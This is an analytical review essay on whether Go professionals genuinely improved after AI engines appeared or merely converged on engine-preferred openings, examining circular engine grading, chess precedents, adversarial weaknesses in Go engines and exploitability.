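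Their score, Move Quality, is the gap with its sign reversed, averaged over a player's 15 moves in a game. The best possible score is 0, which a player gets by copying Leela Zero on every move. Before February 2017, players fell short of this by an average of 2.47 points per move. Afterwards, the shortfall was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of 30.5 percent. The gain grew gradually, from about 0.22 points in the first quarter after the release to as much as 1.3 points. Before the release, scores had been rising by only 0.007 points per quarter. An earlier version by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), with 60 more games, reached the same conclusion.

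Choi and colleagues had no records of who used an engine or how much, so they used the match rate, which is how often players chose the engine's first choice, to show that the gain came from learning. If players had learned from engines, the match rate should have risen. It was flat before 2017 and rose afterwards. Since professionals can't consult an engine during a game, the researchers take the rise as confirmation that the players had learned from AI beforehand.

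This is convincing evidence of where the moves came from. But it isn't independent evidence of their quality, because every additional match automatically adds a perfect zero to the Move Quality average. The two measures would rise together even if some of Leela Zero's first choices were worse than the moves they replaced. The match rate even makes the quality score harder to interpret, because stronger evidence that players took their moves from engines is also stronger reason to suspect that they copied the engines' mistakes.

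Circularity matters most when the engine ranks moves of similar value. Choi and colleagues compared players under 27, who were probably quicker to take up engines, with older players. After 2017, the younger group's rate of matching Leela Zero's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more than the older group's, but their rate of choosing any of its top five moves rose by only 1.8 points more. The other 1.3 points must have come from replacing moves that Leela Zero already ranked second to fifth. Choi and colleagues find this pattern persuasive because people who learn from an engine would concentrate on its best move. But an engine's top five moves in an opening are often close in value, and small errors can easily put them in the wrong order.

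### Age, country and a weaker program

The other comparisons in the study also concern exposure to AI. Choi and colleagues found that younger players' Move Quality rose 0.203 points more than older players' did, after allowing for differences between individual players and their opponents. Older players used engines too, so the researchers think this difference understates the full effect. The effect was greatest when both players were young.

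Players in China and South Korea improved significantly more than players in Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted much less interest. On Google's index of search interest, AlphaGo scored 100 in China, 92 in South Korea and 4 in Japan. Weaker professionals gained somewhat more than the best ones. The top tenth improved by up to 44.8 percent and the bottom two tenths by up to 49.3 percent.

These findings fit real learning, but they also fit convergence, since the people who spend the most time with engines should come to play most like them. If everyone moves toward the same set of choices, the differences between strong and weak players will also shrink. When both players have studied with engines, they are more likely to stay in positions where they know the engine's answer. The study also reports that younger players began to win more often against older ones. This is a different kind of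 evidence because wins don't depend on an engine's grading.

Choi and colleagues tried to rule out that any computer practice would have had the same effect. They looked at Crazy Stone, a program released in 2015 with a rating just under 2,000, compared with about 3,800 for the best humans. Players' marks did not rise after its release. The researchers conclude that players benefited from the later engines' superior play rather than from more opportunities to practise.

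The result counts against practice alone as the explanation, but it can't distinguish improvement from convergence, because both predict it. Professionals had little reason to copy Crazy Stone, which was much weaker than they were. If they had copied it, they would have moved toward its preferences, and there would be no reason to expect higher scores from Leela Zero. A more informative test would check whether players who learn from a strong program with different opening preferences from Leela Zero's also get higher scores from Leela Zero.

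### How large the errors would have to be

The error bound from the previous section gives how large Leela Zero's errors would have to be to account for the entire gain of 0.756 points. If players changed one move in ten, its estimates for the old and new moves would each have to be off by 3.8 points, always in favour of the new move. If players changed half of their opening moves, errors of about 0.76 points would be enough.

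Nobody knows the true share, because the match rate gives only the net change and a new opening also alters the positions that follow. A share of one half is possible for the first 30 moves. Even then, for bias to explain the whole gain, Leela Zero would have to favour the new moves over the old ones by an average of 1.5 points across half of all opening moves. It seems unlikely that a program that beats every professional could be so consistently wrong, so some of the gain is probably real. But the bound doesn't rule out a smaller bias that could account for a third or a half of it.

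The drop in large mistakes is the easiest part of the gain to trust, because an engine would have to be badly wrong about a position to report a ten-point loss where there was none. Choi and colleagues found that players made about a third fewer errors of ten points or more. They write that players improved mainly by making fewer of these errors and by reducing the size of their worst mistake.

Their own figures, however, suggest that the drop in large errors explains only a small part of the improvement. A gain of 0.756 points on each of 15 moves adds up to 11.3 points per game. Large errors fell by 0.055 per player per game, which would account for only 1.1 points even if each one had lost 20. The worst mistake of the opening shrank by 1.43 points on average, so roughly 10 of the 11.3 points came from the player's other moves. Most of those moves had fallen only a few points short to begin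 with, and errors in the engine's estimates can distort differences of that size much more easily.

### Grading the games again

An obvious check is to grade similar games with a different engine. Gao (2022), in *PGD*, used KataGo to grade 98,043 professional games from 1950 to 2021, taken from Go4Go, the same source Choi and colleagues had used. KataGo ran only 100 simulations per move, and 1,000 where a move caused a large swing. After AlphaGo appeared, the average loss per move fell rapidly, both in win rate and in points of the final score. The match rate rose steeply, especially in the first 50 moves. Gao describes this as professionals beginning to imitate the AI's preferred moves.

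The rise is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Leela Zero. The result in points is also useful because win rates can swing widely when a game is close. Gao argues that this problem, along with an inability to adjust to a different komi, made early versions of Leela Zero poorly suited to human games. In Choi and colleagues' data, only 38 percent of the records came from games with a komi of 7.5. A wrong komi affects the estimates for both moves being compared, so much of the error should cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Gao's results also suggest that this error did not produce the trend.

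Gao's data also show how far an engine's percentages can be from human results. When the komi rises from 5.5 to 7.5 points, KataGo's estimate of Black's chance of winning falls 17 percentage points, from 56 to 39 percent. In the actual games, Black won 53.2 percent at the lower komi and 46.9 percent at the higher, a drop of 6.3 percentage points. On this evidence, a change of one percentage point in KataGo's estimate corresponds to a change of a little over a third of a percentage point in professionals' results. The conversion is rough because games with different komi come from different periods and countries.

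The blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, whose author has played competitively, argues that the 2023 paper's own data point to a minimal effect on human performance. A gain of 0.598 points per move does look small, but over the 30 moves that each player makes in the first 60, it adds up to about 18 points on KataGo's scale, or perhaps 7 in human results against an opponent who has not improved. That would be a substantial advantage if KataGo is right about the moves, though it would disappear against an opponent who has studied just as much.

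Re-grading with KataGo is still a limited test of shared error, because KataGo has a similar design and players have learned from it too. It does help with errors that arose by chance in one program, which may not appear in the other, because Wu trained KataGo separately and added several techniques, including some revived from older Go programs.

| Study | Teachers | Evaluator | Independence of the evaluator |
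|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, 2020 and 2021 | AlphaGo's published games, then Leela Zero and similar engines | Leela Zero | Very low: the same program as a main teacher |
| Shin and colleagues, 2023 | AlphaGo's published games, then Leela Zero, KataGo and similar engines | KataGo, 10,000 simulations per move | Low: a separately trained relative of Leela Zero, and itself a teacher in the later years |
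| Choi and colleagues, 2025 | Leela, Leela Zero, KataGo and the Korean program Handol | Leela Zero, version of May 2020 | Very low: a later version of a main teacher |
| Gao, 2022 | AlphaGo's published games, then Leela Zero, KataGo and similar engines | KataGo, 100 to 1,000 simulations per move | Low: the same relationship as in the 2023 study, with a shallower search |

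## Did Go players copy openings or improve their judgment?

Players can earn higher marks after studying with an engine either by memorising its moves and repeating them when the same position comes up, or by learning to judge positions better, including ones they have never studied. Better judgment would help throughout a game, not only in familiar positions, and it is closer to what people usually mean when they say that AI has improved human decisions.

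In their 2023 paper, Shin and colleagues tested whether players had "simply memorized and replicated" the AI's decisions without understanding the logic behind them. Three of their tests concern the quality of moves and two concern novelty.

### Tests of move quality

The most direct test leaves out the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The marks for the other 60 percent still rose after 2016, much as they did for all moves. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the average rose only because more moves scored a perfect 100.

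This test doesn't rule out memorisation, though, because memorising changes which moves are left in it. Suppose that before AI, 40 moves in every 100 match the engine's choice. Another 30 miss an important move and lose 4 points each, and the last 30 lose only half a point each because the position offers several good options. The 60 mismatches then lose 2.25 points on average. Now suppose players memorise the engine's answer in 15 of the 30 positions where they were losing 4 points, and change nothing else. Those 15 moves now match and drop out of the test, and the remaining 45 lose 1.67 points on average. The marks for "moves that differ from the engine" rise by 0.58 points, although players choose the same moves as before in all 45 positions. If players had instead memorised answers in the half-point positions, the marks would have fallen. The test can't show which of these happened.

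This test also counts some remembered engine moves as differing from the AI. A player might remember an engine's second suggestion, or Leela Zero's first choice in a position where KataGo ranks another move higher.

Another test is whether play also improved later in the game. By move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence that no earlier game in the database contains, so Shin and colleagues reasoned that nobody could have memorised the best move from there on. They divided the first 60 moves into blocks of ten and found that marks had risen in moves 21 to 50 as well as in the first 20. This is good evidence that players weren't just reciting whole games from memory, but they could still have been remembering patterns on part of the board.

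The researchers also examined how players reply when an opponent deviates from the engine's choices. For example, if the first two moves of a game matched KataGo's choices and the third did not, they graded the fourth. These replies improved too, so players can't have relied only on sequences in which both sides play the engine's top move.

But players who prepare with an engine can study replies to other moves as well. The test also draws mostly on cases that are easy to memorize. If every move had the overall 40 percent chance of matching KataGo's choice, at least one of the first three moves would differ from it in 94 percent of games. The match rate in openings may be higher, but many of the replies in this test must still come within the first few moves, where players have the least to remember.

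### Tests of novelty

The other two tests address whether players found their new moves themselves. When Shin and colleagues counted only the new moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, novelty still rose after 2016. So players didn't get all of their new moves by copying that choice, although they may have taken some from further down an engine's list or from another engine.

In the last test, the researchers had an engine play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the database, dating them just before superhuman AI arrived. Human moves that repeated one of these sequences then no longer counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

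This shows that players weren't replaying complete openings from games between engines. It is a weak test of whether they borrowed ideas from engines, because 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves each. An engine playing itself also keeps to the lines it rates most highly, while human opponents often play moves outside those lines. If a player learns an engine's idea for one corner and uses it when the other corners are different, the sequence still counts as new.

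None of the five tests deals with shared error. KataGo grades the moves in the three tests of quality, and the two tests of novelty don't measure whether the new moves were good. Evidence against memorisation could make shared error a larger concern. A player who has memorised one overrated move repeats the mistake only when that position arises, but one who has learned an engine's general tendency to overrate such moves will make the same mistake in new positions, and will get higher marks there too if KataGo has the same bias.

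### Gains that stop around move 50

If players' judgment had improved in general, their marks should have risen in the middle of the game as well. The 2023 paper doesn't cover that stage, since its analysis stops at move 60. It stops there because earlier work had found that learning from AI was concentrated in the opening.

That work includes the 2020 paper, in which Shin and colleagues plotted the average gap for each block of ten moves. The drop after Leela Zero's release appears in moves 1 to 50. In moves 51 to 140, the curve for the latest period matches the curve from before AlphaGo.

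The gap is also largest in the middle game, so players had the most to learn there. Shin and colleagues suggest that professionals may have tried to improve this part of their play and failed. Middle-game positions are very complex and differ from one match to the next, which may keep players from discovering new principles. If so, players would do better to work on their openings. This explanation is quite close to saying that players improved where positions repeat and they could remember what to do.

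Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared younger players with older ones. Younger players gained 0.203 points per move more over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 more over the first 180. Much of this drop occurs because the longer average spreads the opening gain over six times as many moves. If younger players had gained nothing extra after move 30, the average would have fallen to 0.034. The remaining 0.016 implies an average extra gain of about 0.02 points per move from move 31 to move 180, about a tenth of the gain in the opening.

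This estimate is rough because it excludes games that ended before move 180. It would also miss any middle-game improvement that younger and older players shared equally. But it matches the 2020 paper's finding that most of the measured change happened early.

Choi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty. At the start of a game, players have the most moves to choose from and are least able to work out the consequences, so they used to rely on convention, and an engine's advice is most useful. They argue that moves become easier to evaluate as the board fills up. The 2020 paper's figures don't fit this well, since professionals fell further short of the engine in the middle game than in the opening. An explanation based on memory relies only on the fact that openings recur and middle games don't.

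### Memory works one corner at a time

The blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* argues that the tests in the 2023 paper rest on a mistaken view of what Go players memorise. In chess, the whole position matters to the next move, and players memorise whole positions. Go players usually begin in the corners and along the sides, leaving the centre mostly empty. They learn local sequences, called *joseki*, for each corner. Early in the game, the sequences in different corners hardly affect each other, so a player can use a familiar one in one corner whatever is happening in the others.

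A position can therefore be new as a whole even though the players know every part of it. The author, a competitive player, describes a practice game that from move 7 matched none of the 80,000 games in a database. By move 36, both players had still made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. The author estimates that a typical tournament game requires only five to ten real decisions before move 60.

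If that is right, the tests on moves 21 to 60 and on replies to an opponent's deviation are much weaker evidence that players' judgment improved. In the early game, engines and strong players often consider more than ten moves about equally good. An opponent who avoids KataGo's first choice will usually play another of these, and the player will know how to respond.

Shin and colleagues have a partial answer. KataGo grades each move in the context of the whole board, so a player who recites a corner sequence that doesn't suit the stones elsewhere should score worse. Choosing a suitable sequence takes judgment, even if the player has memorised the moves. They also claim only that memorisation can't be the sole explanation, so it could still be a large part. The post shows that their tests can't measure how large, but it doesn't show that judgment played no part. Its author also knows players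 who have clearly used AI to improve.

Players' use of the clock is some evidence that doesn't depend on any engine. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that after engines became public, professionals spent less time on standard corner patterns and more on the later stages of the game. The researchers attribute this to players having already worked out the patterns with an engine before the game. This supports the post's claim that professionals play much of the opening from memory.

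Preparation of this kind can still be an advantage. A player who memorises a better sequence gets a better position, and one who saves time in the opening can think longer about difficult moves later. But such an advantage doesn't show that the player would choose better moves in a position nobody had prepared.

### What an early mistake costs

The post also objects to measuring quality by win rate. On an empty board, the engine on the author's computer gives White a 60 percent chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 points but only 44 percent with a komi of 6.5. One point of territory is therefore worth about 16 percentage points of win rate at the start of a game, but it may hardly change the win rate later, when one side is well ahead.

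At the author's conversion rate, the 2023 paper's total gain of about 18 percentage points over a player's first 30 moves is worth a little more than one point of territory. A single point can decide a close game, but in most professional games the players go on to make many larger mistakes.

The author accepts that this objection doesn't affect comparisons between moves at the same stage of the game. It therefore can't explain why openings scored higher after 2016 than before. It does affect comparisons between the opening and the middle game, which partly undermines the post's conclusion that players have not improved after move 60. If many middle-game positions are already lopsided, an improvement worth a point of territory will barely change the win rate. But the scale must still have some sensitivity at that stage, because the largest gaps appear there.

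### More new games, fewer patterns

Researchers can measure convergence without deciding which moves are good. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues examined standard corner patterns in 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight moves in a corner, with players alternating, and used the first corner where a contest developed.

Before engines became public, each year's four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 percent of all patterns played. Afterwards, the top four's share rose to as much as 37 percent. The most common pattern of the AI era had hardly ever appeared before, but it soon accounted for 18.7 percent of play. The previously popular patterns quickly fell out of use.

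The researchers also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of all the shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index H equals 1/n when n patterns are equally common. It rose from around 0.005 to 0.05, so the variety of play fell from the equivalent of 200 equally common patterns to 20.

Choi and colleagues describe the new patterns as better because they leave the two players' chances of winning more evenly balanced. Those chances come from an engine, so this claim is circular in the same way as the marks for individual moves. The shares, however, come directly from the game records, so they don't depend on an engine's evaluation of the patterns.

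The change was greatest among the strongest players. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8 percent of the patterns used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those used by the bottom tenth. In 2003, the same ten made up about 4 and 2.5 percent. Choi and colleagues think stronger players can make better use of the patterns because an engine doesn't explain its choices, and a player has to work out how to continue once the pattern ends.

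That would be a sign of understanding, since anyone can copy eight moves. But top players may also have studied more with engines or faced more opponents who knew the new patterns. The comparison does give one reason to doubt that marks simply track how much players converge on common patterns. In the other study by Choi and colleagues, the weakest professionals' marks rose more than those of the strongest, although the strongest had converged more. But the difference in marks was small, and the two studies cover different sets of moves.

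Novelty could rise while variety fell because the two measures make different comparisons. The Novelty Index compares a game with everything played before it, while the concentration figures compare patterns used in the same year. If all players drop their old patterns and take up the same few new ones, their games will differ from past games but closely resemble each other.

The Novelty Index also covers the whole board, while the concentration study covers only one corner. Two players can use the year's most popular pattern in one corner and still produce a new game by playing differently elsewhere. The practice game that became unique at move 7 shows how easily this happens. The Novelty Index could therefore rise whether players are exploring on their own or all adopting the same recommendations.

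Players can agree with engines without having copied them. Beheim points out that engines trained without human games rediscovered many openings that people already played. When people and engines find the same opening independently, their agreement is some evidence that it is good. But if players learned the patterns that spread after 2017 from engines, their choices are not independent evidence for those patterns. Players probably did learn one of them this way, since it rose from almost nothing to 18.7 percent of play so soon after engines became public.

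### Tension on the board

Convergence in the opening doesn't show whether players changed how they handle the rest of the game. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question by measuring "strategic tension", which is how closely events in different parts of the board depend on each other.

KataGo first estimates who will end up owning each intersection, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The researchers then divide the board into groups of connected stones and contested empty zones. They add a stone at a random empty point, record how the estimated ownership changes, and repeat this with several stones. If two areas tend to change together, they draw a link between them. The link is stronger when the areas are close, and its strength also depends on how many empty points adjoin each group and how large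 each contested zone is.

The links form a table of numbers, and the tension is the table's largest eigenvalue. Tension is high when many areas are strongly linked, so that a move in one place can change the prospects of stones in several others, and low when the board has split into separate contests that players can settle one at a time. To compare whole games, the researchers add up the average tension over the first 200 moves.

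They applied this to professional games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension was fairly stable until 2007 and began to rise around 2008. It peaked in 2016–2019, after AlphaGo, and then settled at a higher level than before. Since 2016, tension in professional games has been close to that in Leela Zero's games against itself, which is only slightly higher in the middle of the game.

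Superhuman engines can't have started a rise that began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise began when early programs such as Crazy Stone were appearing with a new search method. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, and the 2015 release of Crazy Stone had no effect on the marks that Choi and colleagues measured. The sample also includes tournaments such as the LG Cup, which didn't exist in 1980, so the mix of players changed over the period. AI more plausibly explains the later peak than the whole trend.

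### Style separated from skill

In games from 2018 and 2019, Cerioli and colleagues found that tension falls steadily from beginners to the strongest amateurs, so higher tension is not a sign of better play. Beginners crowd their stones together and leave many fights unresolved, and random moves also produce very high tension. If professionals had kept improving in the way amateurs do, their tension should have fallen. The researchers conclude that professionals instead adopted a style closer to that of neural-network engines.

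Two further measures, the distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones, distinguish this style from a beginner's muddled play. Beginners play close to the previous move and capture often, while random moves are scattered across the board. Professionals and engines form a separate group, and over the decades professionals have moved closer to the engines within it, mainly because their games now involve more captures.

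Professionals have become more like engines in how strongly different areas of the board depend on each other, but not in every visible habit. Compared with professionals before 2016, modern ones play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones. A varied set of programs from computer Go tournaments does the opposite in both respects.

Measuring tension with KataGo is less circular than grading moves with it. Choosing KataGo's top-ranked move doesn't automatically raise the tension, and the researchers found that changes in tension were only weakly related to changes in win rate. They also compared KataGo's ownership estimates with Leela Zero's in 50 positions and found correlations mostly between 0.70 and 0.98 on empty points. That supports the estimates for individual positions, but the researchers didn't recalculate the historical trend with Leela Zero,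 and the two engines are similar enough to make some of the same mistakes.

The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. The study shows that professionals now play in more complex positions. Showing that AI taught them to handle complexity would require comparing their mistakes in such positions with those of earlier professionals, but the study gives error rates only for games since 2016.

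Error rates show where the difficult decisions are. Cerioli and colleagues counted moves that lost more than 3 points of territory by KataGo's estimate, while both players still had at least a 10 percent chance of winning. Professionals made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves. The rate rose to between 5 and 10 percent in the middle of the game and approached 15 percent around moves 170 to 190, so better openings would not remove most of these errors.

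The rise in tension suggests another explanation for the missing middle-game gains. Professionals may have improved at that stage but now face harder positions, so they still fall short of the engine by the same amount as before. Or they may be no better than before, if the extra tension makes little difference to how hard it is to find a good move. Researchers could test this by comparing players from before and after 2016 in equally tense positions at the same stage of the game, but they would still need a grader whose judgment of those positions they had reason to trust.

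## Checking the engine against solved positions, other engines and its known mistakes

The safest grader would never be wrong. Chess has such a grader for positions with only a few pieces left, because programs have worked out the result of every one and listed them in a *tablebase*. To build a tablebase, a program starts from finished positions, such as checkmates, and works backwards. It marks a position as won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that the opponent can win. The program repeats this step until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws.

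In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used tablebases to grade human moves in positions with at most six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an online chess server and 880,000 by players in top international tournaments.

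They considered using an engine but decided against it. An engine may rate one move above another even though both lead to the same result, so a lower rating doesn't prove that a move is a mistake. Using an engine to label mistakes would mix the player's errors with quirks in the engine's ratings.

The blunder rate fell smoothly as players' ratings rose. Ratings come from wins and losses, and tablebases are computed from the rules, so this link between good moves and good results doesn't depend on any engine's evaluations. The 2020 Go paper's comparison of winners and losers couldn't show a link independent of an engine, because its grades came from Leela Zero.

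The difficulty of a position affected blunder rates even more than the player's skill did. Anderson and colleagues measured difficulty by the share of legal moves that are blunders. Raising this share by 20 percentage points affected amateurs' blunder rate more than a difference of 600 rating points. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90 percent of moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30 percent were. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. So even a perfect grader's averages can shift when the positions change.

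Tablebases cover only the end of a chess game. A game starts with 32 pieces, and by 2016 the largest tablebases covered seven and took up more than a hundred terabytes. In Go, the board fills up instead of emptying, and complete solutions exist only for very small boards. Erik van der Werf's program solved the 5-by-5 board in 2002 and showed that Black can win the whole board. Its corners are too close together for anything like a professional opening. So although solved positions can expose an engine's mistakes, they can't confirm its evaluation of the moves where professionals' marks rose most.

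### The dispute over the world chess champions

For whole games, researchers have to use engines that can be wrong. Chess players argued about relying on such engines a decade before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In 2006 Guid and Bratko, in *Computers choose*, tried to work out who was the strongest world champion. They used the engine Crafty to grade the moves that fourteen champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik, had played in title matches. Crafty looked 12 plies ahead, or six moves by each side. Each champion's score was how much worse, on average, Crafty rated his moves than its own choices, measured in pawns. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first.

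Crafty was rated at about 2620, below many of the champions. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the method measured who played most like Crafty. Crafty would come first by definition, and stronger engines would tend to score worse the less they resembled it, even though they would beat it easily. Riis also gave examples of Crafty's mistakes. In one, it deducted more than two pawns for a crushing bishop move by Kasparov against Nigel Short and left the move out of its twenty best.

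Bratko and Guid replied that a weak grader can still put players in the right order. In their example, a player finds the best move in a share p of positions and the computer does so in a share c. There are n inferior moves, and anyone who errs is equally likely to choose any of them. The computer approves of the player's move when both are right or when both make the same mistake:

share approved = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c) / n

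If the computer is right 70 percent of the time (c) and each position has ten inferior moves, players who are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time get scores of 63.3, 56.6 and 49.9 percent. These scores are much lower than the players' true accuracy, but they rank the players correctly. The third player gains nothing from being as strong as the computer.

The formula assumes that the player and the computer make mistakes independently. Suppose the second player learned from this computer. The player is still right in 80 percent of positions, but every mistake is now one the computer also makes. The computer marks as correct the 70 percent of moves where both are right and the 20 percent where both make the same mistake, so the player scores 90 percent. The better player, who learned elsewhere and is right 90 percent of the time, still scores 63.3 percent.

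Most of the champions played before strong chess programs existed, so it was reasonable to assume that their play was independent of the engine. Kramnik, who made very few errors by Crafty's standard, was a possible exception. Frank Dixon, a reader whose letter appeared with Riis's article, suggested that Kramnik might be the first world champion to have trained with computers, and thought that any comment on his low error rate should take this into account.

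### What stronger chess engines changed

*Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* describes how Guid and Bratko later tested the ranking. They first varied Crafty's search depth from 2 to 12 plies and drew 100 random samples of 500 positions. Capablanca had the best score in 95 percent of the combinations of depth and sample. Then they used three stronger engines, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. At every depth, all three ranked Capablanca ahead of Max Euwe and Euwe ahead of Steinitz, as Crafty had.

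When Rybka 3 graded all fourteen champions, the order was much the same as with Crafty, but Kasparov moved ahead of Anatoly Karpov, and Bobby Fischer's score improved considerably. So Riis had good reason to suspect that Crafty undervalued Kasparov, but the ranking as a whole did not just measure how closely players resembled Crafty. The two engines' rankings differed mainly in how they ordered players with close scores.

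The programs agreed much less about individual positions. Guid and Bratko show one position from a 1914 game that ten programs, each searching 12plies, rated from −0.35 to +0.20 pawns. Most such disagreements cancel out over thousands of moves, unless the players learned from one of the programs.

Using a stronger engine also leaves unanswered Riis's objection that when several moves keep a draw, the best one in practice depends on the opponent. *Game Intelligence* (2023), which used the much stronger engine Stockfish on championship games up to 2023, notes that playing the engine's top moves does not usually win games at the highest level. It therefore adds a second score that credits players for departing from the engine's advice when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

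*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* compares players with an engine about as strong as they are, and reports that players can get better results by departing from the engine's choice. A stronger engine can spot an attack that Crafty missed, but its ratings still assume an opponent who plays as well as it does.

### When engines agree

Agreement between two engines is informative only if they would probably have made different mistakes. Modern Go engines learn from self-play and share much of their design, so a position that is rare in one engine's training games will probably be rare in another's, and neither engine will have been trained much on it.

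Gao's re-grading with KataGo is the most direct check of the professional record against another engine. Cerioli and colleagues compared KataGo's and Leela Zero's forecasts of who would own an empty point in 50 positions from AlphaGo's games against professionals. The forecasts typically differed by 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from −1 to +1, while random guesses would differ by about 0.67. Even where the forecasts differed most, the engines broadly agreed on which groups would survive.

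This check is least reassuring about openings, because the correlation between the two forecasts was lower early in the game and the sample began only at move 20. The researchers compared forecasts of territory, but two engines can agree about territory and still rank the next moves differently.

### A class of positions that Go engines misjudge

In some positions, the strong Go engines agree with each other and are all badly wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict their replies. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo ran 10 million passes of search per move, a thousand times as many as in the 2023 study of professional openings, the program still won 72 percent.

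The program is not a strong Go player. *Human games*, a page of game records from the same project, includes two games in which a novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The program beats KataGo by steering toward positions where a large group of KataGo's stones forms a closed ring. KataGo greatly overestimates how safe these groups are. In the games KataGo loses, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the ring is captured.

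Other engines have the same weakness. *Vision transformer*, another page from the project, lists Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as examples. Wu, KataGo's developer, tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, and reports in a comment on the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that all three misjudged them massively, as KataGo did. A researcher who graded these positions with KataGo and checked the grades with Leela Zero would find that the engines agreed, and might conclude that both were right.

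Wu suspects that the networks count the empty points next to a group by passing information from stone to stone. If the stones form a loop, the count can go round it and include the same points more than once. The mistake survives training because large loops are rare. This explanation depends partly on the networks being convolutional, which means that each point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours.

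Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that part in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go engine with a transformer, a type of network without this restriction. An attacking program adapted to the new engine beat it in 78 percent of games. The researchers conclude that convolutional networks are not the root cause and that self-play training is a likely remaining cause. If they are right, a grader with a different type of network offers little protection against shared error unless it was also trained differently.

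### Repairs, and what they mean for grading

Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games have started from ring positions. The original attacking program soon won almost no games against the retrained networks, but after further training it won 47 percent against a network from May 2023. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker that won 56 percent against a network from May 2024, even though KataGo ran 65,536 passes per move. They also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of training in which the attacker and defender improved in turn. A new attacker still won 81 percent of games against the final defender when the defender searched lightly. The repairs protected KataGo only against the attacks it had trained on, and new variations of the same idea still beat it.

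Ring positions can't explain why professionals' marks rose, because they hardly ever arise in ordinary play. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, and that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. Suppose one game in a thousand contained such a position in its first 60 moves, and KataGo misjudged one move in it by the full 100 points. The average over all graded moves would be off by less than 0.002 points, while the rise in the 2023 study was about 0.6. In the games the project describes in detail, the ring closes only around move 200 or later.

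These mistakes do weaken the argument that a superhuman engine must be close to right everywhere. The error bound set out earlier holds only if no estimate is off by more than a small amount, and here a superhuman engine is off by almost 100 points. Professionals had used KataGo for about three years before the attack appeared and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. An opening move that engines overrate by one or two points would be much harder to notice, because it would seldom decide a game. The engines' strength and popularity are therefore weak evidence that they rate the new openings correctly, though none of this shows that they overrate them.

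Engines have had at least one weak spot in the opening, the "flying dagger", a complicated corner pattern associated with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. Earlier engines were known to have trouble with it, and KataGo trained on hand-made positions to correct the problem. Tseng and colleagues' transformer engine, which did not have those positions, misplayed the pattern and lost to the professional Ryan Li. It then won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid the pattern.

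This weakness matters more for grading than the rings do because it affects the part of the game that the studies graded. Researchers could find the professional games that contain the pattern and grade them with versions of KataGo from before and after the repair. The difference would show how much a real engine error in the opening can change players' marks.

### Exploitability

Game theory offers a measure of quality that doesn't need a trusted engine, and researchers have applied it to poker. *Exploitability* is how much a perfect opponent who knew a player's strategy could win from it on average, beyond what that opponent could secure against perfect play:

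exploitability = best average result against this strategy − value of the game

The value of a game is the average result when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors it is zero. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the opponent averages 0.25 points per round. No other reply does better, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. This figure follows from the rules of the game, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

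Such a measure would be useful in poker because professionals have also learned from programs. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top players, partly with bets many times larger than the money already in the pot. Noam Brown, who led its development, says in *AI Finds A Way* that professionals now all train with bots and that these "overbets" have become much more popular in high-stakes games. He says they work only in the right situations and with the right balance of hands. A player who copied the size of the bets but not the balance would be easier to beat, and so more exploitable, even though their match rate with Libratus could rise.

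The main obstacle is computation. Wang and colleagues note that exact figures are feasible only for some small games. Researchers have calculated a minimum for certain poker variants, but their method relies on poker-specific knowledge. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so an exact figure is infeasible. An attacking program gives a minimum for an engine, because a perfect opponent would do at least as well. Training such a program against a human professional would take far more games than any person could play.

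The calculation also requires the player's whole strategy, including how they would play hands they have never held, but records of human games contain only a sample of it. Exploitability measures the worst case, which may have little to do with ordinary results. KataGo is highly exploitable but far stronger than human professionals in normal play. A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each option at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero, but wins nothing on average from an opponent who always plays rock.

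### Models that predict human moves

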